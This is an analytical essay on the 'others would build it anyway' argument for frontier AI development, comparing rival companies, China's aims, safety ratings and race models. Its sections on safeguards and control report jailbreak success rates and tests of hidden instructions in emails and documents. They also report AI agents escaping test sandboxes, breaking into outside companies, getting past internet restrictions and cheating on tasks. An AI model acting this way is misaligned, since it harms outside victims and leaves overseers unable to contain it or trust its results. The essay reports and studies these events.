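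Money is a better reason to expect others to continue in the near term. If Anthropic alone stopped, its customers would take their work to OpenAI or Google, which would then have more to spend on their next models. Chinese companies are investing for commercial reasons too. According to *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews, ByteDance has raised its planned capital spending to as much as $70 billion, and Tencent's quarterly capital spending rose 176 per cent in a year to 52.8 billion yuan.

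Armed forces also want AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. An army could do this with systems far weaker than the ones that worry Amodei, so military demand alone doesn't imply a push to build the most advanced systems.

Going by the measured lags, at least eight organisations can train models that are no more than about half a year behind the frontier: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. The evidence is thinner for xAI, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, MiniMax and Xiaomi, but including them would bring the total to 14.

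*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a much larger count from a 2020 survey, which found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as very capable people. Few of those projects could have paid for a frontier training run.

No single company can stop the other 13, but the US and Chinese governments could together stop all 14, because each company has its headquarters in one of those two countries.

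### Grace's reply

Grace disputes the idea that nobody can change the course of technology. She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food and geoengineering. By her account, the American drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Small obstacles can also cause long delays. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. About 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses in 1930 alone. Grace infers that economic forces are weaker than people usually think.

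Her opponents could also use some of the examples on her list. Germany closed its nuclear power stations while China was building dozens. France banned fracking, and the United States used it to become the world's largest gas producer. In these cases, one country's restraint had little effect on countries that wanted to go ahead. Her better examples are technologies for which very different countries adopted similar rules without a treaty, such as the genetic modification of human embryos.

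Grace also asks whether rivals would even want to build a system that might kill them. In her simplest game, each of two players has ten units of wealth, building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. Both players should then build whatever the other does, as in an ordinary arms race. She next supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that everyone loses everything. The expected results, with Ash's first, are:

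| | Birch builds | Birch abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Ash builds | −6, −6 | −1, −10 |
| Ash abstains | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each player does best by copying the other. If Birch abstains, Ash should abstain too, because building alone means giving up one unit for an even chance of gaining or losing ten, an expected loss of one. If Birch builds, Ash expects to lose ten by abstaining but only six by building too.

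The result depends on the chance of disaster, *p*. Building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 45 per cent. If the other player builds, joining in is worth −1 − 10*p* and abstaining is worth −10, so joining in is better when *p* is below 90 per cent. Each player should therefore always build when *p* is below 45 per cent, never build when it is above 90 per cent, and do what the other does in between.

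Grace acknowledges that her numbers are invented, and that human extinction would be far worse than losing ten times the cost of a project. If the loss from disaster is 100 units instead of ten, the lower threshold falls to about 8 per cent while the upper one stays at 90. A rival that sees even a moderate risk would then stop if the leader stopped, but would build if the leader built. The upper threshold stays high because, in the model, a second builder adds no risk.

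Each player acts on its own estimate of *p*. If Birch thinks the risk is 2 per cent, it will build regardless of what Ash does, even if the true risk is 50 per cent. Grace hopes that good information would do much to deter players from building, since no rational government wants to lose power to a machine it can't control. Defenders of the anyway argument can accept her game and reply that the people running rival companies believe the risk is low. Her more detailed models, in which the players divide their effort between safety and speed, give different results for different plausible inputs.

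### Four cases of restraint

Some rivals have stopped, some have cheated and some never started. In the case people most often compare with AI, the race for the atomic bomb, Germany had largely given up without the Allies knowing. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the German army began a uranium programme the next year. Scientists who had fled Hitler urged Britain and the United States to get a bomb first.

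In 1942, German officials decided against a large bomb program because of its cost and because a bomb would come too late to affect the war, not because of conscience. They left their physicists with a modest reactor project. Leo Szilard had also hurt the German effort by persuading physicists in America to withhold results about fission, which Grace cites as a precedent for AI. The Germans wrongly concluded that ordinary graphite wouldn't work in a reactor and relied on heavy water, which was scarce.

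Until late 1944, when an intelligence team read captured scientists' papers in Strasbourg, the Allies had no firm evidence that the German effort was so small. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined the Manhattan Project because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter a German one. He left Los Alamos that December, after learning that the Germans had given up. Almost none of his colleagues followed, and the project tested its first bomb two months after Germany surrendered.

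*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a government may take risks that make a catastrophe more likely if it wrongly believes it is in a race or misjudges how close the race is. It also cites evidence that Western observers have previously overestimated China's progress in AI.

The Soviet Union, however, did build a bomb, with help from spies, and tested it in 1949. One of its physicists, Georgy Flyorov, had written to Stalin in 1942 urging a Soviet programme after he noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission. According to an essay from the Lowy Institute, Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely in a similar way if American companies achieved superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The Soviet programme grew largely in response to the American one, so we can't tell when Stalin would have built a bomb if nobody else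 had.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is much better evidence for the argument. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and in 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a convention banning such weapons. The Soviet government then expanded its programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

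The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and a laboratory that makes weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines. Many Soviet scientists believed that the Americans were cheating, and the Americans couldn't easily prove otherwise. The United States still kept to the ban. It had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones, so it lost little by abstaining while the Soviet Union kept developing them. A country that gave up frontier AI while its rival continued might lose much more.

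Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have gone better than most people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and today nine do. Sweden gave up its programme, Taiwan and South Korea stopped theirs under American pressure, and South Africa dismantled six finished weapons. Alliances protected some countries that had no bomb of their own. Inspectors could track the reactors, enriched uranium and plutonium that a bomb requires. These efforts failed with India, which made its 1974 explosive using a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and with North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

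The leaders in this case, the United States and the Soviet Union, never stopped. They kept thousands of nuclear warheads while pressing other countries to have none. Their success is good evidence that powerful states can restrain weaker ones, but it is little help in judging whether one great power would stop because another had.

Human reproductive cloning is the closest example of countries holding back from a technology without enforcement between them. Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, after 277 attempts, and Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody has shown that they have cloned a person. Dozens of countries have banned reproductive cloning, though there is no binding global treaty against it. The low success rate would mean many failed pregnancies and sick babies, and few people want a clone when other fertility treatments exist. A doctor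 who tried it could also lose their career. After He Jiankui announced in 2018 that babies had been born from embryos whose genes he had edited, a Chinese court sent him to prison.

The four cases differ from AI in the features that seem to have mattered most:

| | Commercial value | Visibility to outsiders | Scarce inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb | none during the war | very low | uranium, heavy water, huge factories |
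| Soviet biological weapons | none, but the equipment had civilian uses | very low | few |
| Nuclear proliferation | some, from power stations | fairly high with inspections | enriched uranium and plutonium |
| Human cloning | small | low until someone announces a birth | human eggs and specialist staff |
| Frontier AI | very large | high for data centres, low for the models inside | advanced chips |

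AI earns far more money than any of these technologies did, so the disapproval that prevented cloning probably wouldn't stop companies that already have millions of paying customers. A code of conduct without inspections could fail as the biological weapons convention did, because a company can hide what its model does. AI is most like nuclear weapons in how concentrated its inputs are. Few factories make the best chips, and a very large data centre is hard to conceal.

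The comparison with uranium becomes less accurate over time. A bomb still needs several kilograms of plutonium or a larger amount of enriched uranium, but every year better methods reduce the compute needed for a given AI capability. Rendall and colleagues expect these improvements to eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware. Controls on chips could therefore stop others for some years, but would not be enough for a permanent halt.

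### What China is aiming for

If the American companies stopped, the largest remaining group of developers would be in China. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and Kristy Loke argue that China wasn't trying to win the race that American companies describe. They say most of the government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and its top leaders hadn't made AGI a national priority. Official plans concentrated on using AI throughout the economy. They saw no sign of a large state project like the Manhattan Project. They say the real race is between American companies, which use the threat of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

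In another paper, which Rendall and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh says that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some evidence from the US supports this. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later decided this was a sales pitch.

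The Transformer article draws on a study that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it isn't independent support for his view, but it adds evidence from Chinese policy. The "AI+" plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan that runs to 2030 commits the government only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government also had not pooled the country's compute, which Transformer calls a necessary condition for a serious state-led effort. The article also contrasts the roughly $2 billion that Z.ai had raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI. That comparison is a poor guide to Chinese spending as a whole, given ByteDance's budget.

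In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) reads the same policies very differently, arguing that China's leaders see widespread use of AI and frontier breakthroughs as two parts of one strategy. In 2017, a national plan listed general AI models among its research goals. Beijing's city government backed an institute for general AI in 2020, and in 2023 it published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI". In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. That September, Alibaba's chief executive called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

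Part of this disagreement is about what the Chinese term for AGI means. It translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and officials may use it for any model that can do many jobs. Some of Johnson's examples fit this weaker meaning, including a competition in Inner Mongolia for applications of general AI that drew more than 120 businesses. He also acknowledges that Xi's 2018 speech on AI didn't use the term. Johnson makes a good case that Beijing wants Chinese models to equal or beat American ones. He has much weaker evidence that it plans to build something beyond human control, or to do so before anyone else. Alibaba's stated goal does go that far, but it is the company's goal and Beijing may not share it.

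The evidence offered by critics of the race story also has a gap, because China might pursue AGI without spending as American companies do. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) report in *China's Embodied AI* that China supports robots and other AI with physical bodies partly as a path to AGI. The head of Beijing's general AI institute doubts that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI. A small budget for language models therefore doesn't prove that China lacks interest in AGI, though it makes a Chinese breakthrough by the American method less likely.

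Chinese statements from 2026 are mixed. In the spring, *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a survey in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, placed China in the "first tier" of AI development and at a "critical window". In September, Beijing rebuffed American warnings of extinction as "fearmongering" and worried more about AI's effects on society, according to The Straits Times' column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Guidelines that the Party and the State Council issued in October call for systems to monitor AI and respond to emergencies, as VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* explains. They also promote wider use of AI and faster breakthroughs in important technologies.

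In November, *Qiushi* published an article warning that AI might improve so quickly that it developed goals that conflict with people's and threatened human survival. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The *Qiushi* article doesn't call for slowing AI development, and it may not signal a change of policy. Days later, Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

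Chinese companies have begun to talk openly about AI that improves itself. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea". To jacquesthibs, Chinese companies now seem to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. They may be estimating a low *p* in Grace's game, because they don't expect a system that could cause a very large loss.

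Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, warns Americans against mistaking Chinese ambitions for achievements. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but can't turn it into frontier models without more advanced chips. China's aims could also change. Rendall and colleagues agree that China doesn't yet appear to be racing, but think an American race could provoke it into starting. If they are right, the American leaders are helping to create the rival effort they cite as their reason for building.

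China would still not automatically slow down if America did. A government that wants AI in every factory needs models that can write software and work unsupervised for long periods, and the same skills will make those models better at hacking. Chinese companies would therefore probably build systems dangerous enough for serious misuse even if the leading American companies stopped, though later than they would with those companies' help. It is far less certain that they would go on alone to superintelligence. Beijing's current plans for spreading AI through the economy don't require it, but some officials might see an American halt as a chance to take the lead.

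## Whether the next developer would be less careful

The care premise is that rivals would take fewer precautions and that the difference matters. Precautions can be meant to prevent misuse, to keep a model under its makers' control, or to limit how the developer, or a government it works with, uses the power the model gives them.

A developer can do well at one of these and badly at another. A company with excellent filters against misuse may still train a system it can't control. A state laboratory might guard its weights perfectly and keep its model obedient, then use the model to spy on the whole population. A company that publishes its weights can do little to prevent misuse, but it gives up the exclusive power that a closed model would bring. Most published comparisons of companies focus on misuse and control.

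### What the ratings show

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* is the broadest comparison. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, such as whether a company tests for dangerous abilities and whether it protects whistleblowers. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas. An A is worth 4 points, a C 2 and an F 0.

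| Developer | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
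| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

If Anthropic stopped, the loss of care would depend on which company took its place. In early 2026, OpenAI and Google matched the capability of Anthropic's models within weeks, so they are the most likely replacements. OpenAI's score is 0.38 points below Anthropic's, slightly more than the 0.3 points between a C+ and a C. Losing ground to xAI would be much worse, because its score is two full grades below Anthropic's. The company version of the argument is therefore weakest when applied to the rivals that could take over soonest.

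The gap is wider in the national version of the argument. Z.ai and Alibaba scored about 1.8 points below Anthropic, and DeepSeek scored lower still. But Z.ai and Alibaba both scored above xAI, and France's Mistral came last. The grades support the claim that the leading Chinese companies document fewer precautions than the three leading American ones, but not that every American developer is more careful than every Chinese one.

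The companies differ least in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. The best grade is a D+, and six of the nine companies have an F. The reviewers found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy", and gave them credit mainly for their research and their support for outside researchers. Companies with an F could still differ widely, since no grade is lower. But this evidence suggests that the more careful developers have the smallest lead in the kind of care that matters most for preventing loss of control.

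The index has serious weaknesses as a measure of care. Future of Life Institute staff relied mainly on what companies publish, and they acknowledge that they often can't tell poor practice from poor transparency. They couldn't verify the companies' claims or assess how well each company protects its model weights. Ten of the 37 headings concern information sharing, including whether the company answered the institute's own survey, which Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't do. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the framework doesn't suit its way of developing open models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores aren't a certification of how safely any model performs in use.

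In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI addressed the narrower question of what companies have promised in writing. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, Cohere came last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51 per cent, so most of them could do much better without devising new practices.

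These scores measure whether a company has made a promise, and it may do more or less than it promised. They do match the index on control. Stelling and colleagues found the measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped" across the industry, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept.

### Promises and safeguards in China

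By mid-2026, none of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published a safety framework. The index's reviewers gave some credit for general commitments that companies had signed, though one called these "generic and used only as a reference". Z.ai and Alibaba have dedicated safety teams. Z.ai also has procedures for responding to incidents, and it answered the survey.

Chinese companies rely more on the state's rules than on promises of their own. The previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted that binding Chinese rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents give companies there "stronger baseline accountability" on some points than Western companies have. This is an advantage because a company can weaken its own voluntary promises, as the leading American companies have done with some of theirs, but can't rewrite a law. However, the rules target political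 content and social stability more than catastrophic hacking or biological misuse, according to Graham Webster of Stanford University, cited in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Tests of the models give more direct evidence. As part of its July 2026 evaluation of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, CAISI wrote 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. But it refused none of ten other tasks, which involved building a working attack without any stated malice. It answered sensitive questions about biology more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

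GLM-5.2 did better against agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model will read. None of the 31 publicly known attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. GLM-5.2 also held out longer than other open-weight models against an automated attacker that kept revising its attempts, but not as long as the American closed models.

In SaferAI's own test, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks, The Next Web reports, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. CAISI's hacking results may differ because its 30 requests were obviously malicious. If so, GLM-5.2's safeguards stop openly malicious requests but few other dangerous ones.

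CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and tested the American models as the public gets them, with extra programs that screen requests. Z.ai's own service may block more than the bare model does. The comparison is still fair for misuse, since an attacker can download the weights and avoid Z.ai's service.

The most detailed claims about the next version, GLM-5.3, come from researchers at Anthropic, a competitor that gains if customers and governments distrust Z.ai. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, and that the same attacks never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Their result fits what CAISI and SaferAI found in the earlier model.

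Some American closed models are vulnerable too. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### What a publisher of weights can't do

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse, close accounts, and screen each request and answer with a separate program. If someone finds a way past the safeguards, it can fix the weakness for every user at once or withdraw the model. In June 2026, within days of Fable 5's public release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend the model, citing national security. The government lifted its restrictions later that month. The government couldn't have recalled a model that people had already downloaded.

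Kumari (2026) explains in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that refusals are the only safeguard that comes with downloaded weights, and that Anthropic's researchers weakened even those in a copy of GLM-5.3 that still performed most normal tasks. Whoever runs the model is responsible for monitoring, record-keeping and access control, as eWeek tells businesses in *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. Criminals have no reason to do this work, though a hospital may do it well.

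Before releasing a model's weights, a careful publisher can filter dangerous facts out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* found that this filtering was hard to undo in small models. The publisher can also test the finished model and keep the weights private if the results are alarming. After release, even a careful publisher can only warn people and publish better defences.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the model's weights in August 2026 because of its hacking skills, so that selected security partners could test it first. The planned delay was about two weeks. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to a few organisations for much longer, and says that they used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Z.ai's delay is evidence that this rival cares at least somewhat about misuse, but the delay was short and ended in a release that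 Z.ai can't reverse.

The harm from weak safeguards depends on what the model can do. In July, American and British government testers found that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. By Anthropic's count, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on the same benchmark, close to Mythos Preview's 56. A publisher's carelessness about hacking therefore mattered more in the autumn than in the summer.

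Supporters of open weights answer that the same models protect people. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a break-in that summer. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't adapt that fast. Open models help both attackers and defenders, and nobody has measured which they help more. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, so the first weeks after a release probably favour attackers.

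### Failures of control at the careful developers

Hugging Face needed defending because, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped from the test environment and broke into its computers. METR, which investigated, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. In August OpenAI paused any internal work on its next model that didn't meet stricter controls, and announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning.

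In September another OpenAI agent got past a restriction on its internet access during training and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would also pause all other work in which its most capable models use tools.

Anthropic had a similar failure. At the end of July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. It halted external tests of hacking and, for several weeks, paused its riskier training environments.

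Rivals have also had trouble controlling their systems. The Future of Life Institute records that an Alibaba system acted without permission, and the institute's reviewers thought Alibaba had dealt with the incident properly. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 violated its instructions in tests by the security company Irregular. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. METR was reassured that OpenAI seemed to be detecting such behaviour, but warned that later models might hide it better.

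These incidents are poor evidence about which company is more careful. A company that runs many hacking tests gives its models more chances to escape, and a more capable model is more likely to succeed. A company that watches closely and publishes what it finds will also appear to have more accidents. If a rival has reported none, it may have contained its models well, built weaker ones or failed to look. A fair comparison would need the number of breaches per test for models of similar ability, and the time each company took to notice.

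The incidents show that the highest-rated developers couldn't reliably contain the systems they had in 2026, which are weaker than the ones they expect to build. OpenAI lost control of hundreds of agents at once, and the victim announced the attack before OpenAI had identified its cause. Anyone who accepts the argument has to believe that this level of care is both better than a rival's and good enough to change the outcome.

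### Restraint in using the power

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, four of the leading American developers, once banned military uses of their models but reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. xAI has committed to military work "without ideological constraints". American officials accuse DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba of supporting China's armed forces. Z.ai and Alibaba deny this.

Anthropic has shown more restraint than xAI. When the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of its model, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. Yet the Future of Life Institute reviewers criticised its "questionable military engagements". When interviewers asked Amodei about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he didn't know how the military had used the system. He maintained that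 the use hadn't crossed the company's limits, since a human had made the final decision.

A developer can do little to restrain a customer if it doesn't know how that customer used its model. It can refuse to sell, but a government can then go to a less scrupulous supplier. In the national version of the argument, restraint depends mainly on the state, and China's courts and press give its people few ways to object to what their government does with AI. That is a reason to prefer that democracies lead, but it rests on differences in political institutions, which company safety ratings barely measure.

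### If nobody is careful enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accept one half of the care premise and reject the other. In *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, part of the book's online supplement, they argue that reckless companies often compete very well. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years. Boeing's managers played down a flaw in the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. Both companies are still among the largest in their industries. A careless AI company could therefore stay at the frontier, as people who make the anyway argument fear.

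But Yudkowsky and Soares don't think any team using anything like today's methods could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. In their view, people praise Anthropic for its caution only because they are "grading on a curve". They say its plans are vague and that it has changed its voluntary commitments at the last minute when it couldn't meet them. If they are right, replacing a careless developer with a somewhat more careful one would not prevent a catastrophe.

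A defender of the careful developer can reply that nobody knows how wide the gorge is. Let *a* be the amount of care Ash takes, *b* the smaller amount Birch takes, and *T* the amount needed to keep the system under control. Ash succeeds where Birch would fail only if *T* lies between the two, so the benefit of having Ash build the system instead of Birch is

probability that *b* < *T* ≤ *a*.

Suppose Birch's care is 20 on some scale and Ash's is 30. If the threshold *T* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, Ash's extra care has a 10 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe, which is an enormous benefit when the alternative is human extinction. If *T* is certainly above 80, as Yudkowsky and Soares in effect believe, the benefit is zero. Extra care therefore has some value even if the threshold is sharp, as long as there is a real chance that the threshold lies between the two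 developers' levels of care.

The reply is stronger for misuse, where harm comes in many separate attacks. Safeguards that stop nine attackers out of ten are worth having, provided the attackers can't download an equally capable model instead. Some failures to control a model are also survivable. If a company catches a weak model breaking into another firm's computers, it can learn from the failure before it builds a stronger one. This helps only if the lessons still apply to the stronger model, which may be better at hiding what it does.

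No test measures *T*. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Amodei puts the chance of a civilisation-level catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, so he evidently thinks people will probably avoid one. The low grades for control and the break-ins of 2026 suggest that *a* is not yet very high, even at the best companies. In the example, Ash's system still ends in catastrophe 70 per cent of the time. Someone who accepts those odds has good reason to prefer Ash to Birch, but a much stronger reason to want neither to build it yet. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a company that feels forced to build because others are building should be begging world leaders to end the race.

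## How one more careful developer changes a race

A careful developer that joins the race might win it or persuade its rivals to take more care, and either would lower the total risk. But its entry might also make everyone hurry. The leverage premise is that the first effect outweighs the second. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical model of the second effect. Its best-known result is that more teams usually mean more danger, but a new team can also make the race safer in the model.

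### A race in which precautions cost speed

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and only the first one matters. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

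The number *µ* sets how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that drops all its precautions gains at most 1 point, so if *µ* is 10, a weak team can rarely win by being reckless.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors give every team the same enmity.

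Suppose first that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that Ash leads Birch by *D*. If Ash chooses safety *s*, Birch can let Ash win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to Birch. Or it can overtake by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *D*, which is worth almost *s* − *D*. Birch therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*, which means *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

Ash wants to be as safe as it can without tempting Birch to overtake, so it chooses

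*s* = min(1, *D*/*e*).

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, Ash's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. If the enmity is 0.5, Ash can raise its safety to 0.6, and the risk falls to 40 per cent. A leader can be completely safe once its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

More teams make the race more dangerous on average because they leave less space between the best two. When *n* capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two is 1/(*n* + 1). At *e* = 1 the average risk is therefore

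1 − 1/(*n* + 1) = *n*/(*n* + 1),

which is 2/3 for two teams, 3/4 for three and 5/6 for five. The paper's own formula for this case, 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)), gives the same figures when *µ* and *e* are both 1.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know even that. They thought the last case was close to reality in 2013, because research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. In that case, a team can cut its safety by a small amount *ε* and raise its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Each extra win is worth *s* × *e* more to the team than a rival's win. But the team also runs *ε* more risk in the 1/*n* of races it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

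Their formulas give these risks of disaster when *µ* is 1:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities. With two hostile teams, learning them raises the risk from a half to two thirds. A new entrant brings information as well as competition, because its rivals learn how close the race is each time it publishes a test score.

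Later papers differ on how much harm this does. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that races are usually less risky when every state knows the others' capabilities than when each knows only its own. States compete less when they discover they are far apart in capability, but cut safety drastically when they discover they are close.

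In the 2013 paper, more teams mean more danger, except that extra teams can help when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With *µ* = 6 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Only weak teams take big risks under these conditions, and a weak team rarely beats four others. But leading AI companies know a good deal about each other's capability, because they release models that anyone can test.

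### Where the newcomer ends up

The averages treat a new team as a random draw, but a developer deciding whether to enter may have some idea of where it will rank. If everyone has the same enmity and knows everyone's capability, only the gap between the first two teams matters. Suppose that Birch has a capability of 0.6, Cedar has 0.5, and *e* is 1:

| Ash's capability | Leader | Leader's lead | Risk |
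|---|---|---|---|
| Ash stays out | Birch | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.4 | Birch | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.55 | Birch | 0.05 | 95% |
| 0.9 | Ash | 0.3 | 70% |

Ash lowers the risk only if it leads Birch by more than Birch would have led Cedar. Entering with a large lead can therefore reduce the risk even in this pessimistic model, but entering as a close second increases it. The danger in the model is greatest when developers are almost level, as the leading American companies were in early 2026.

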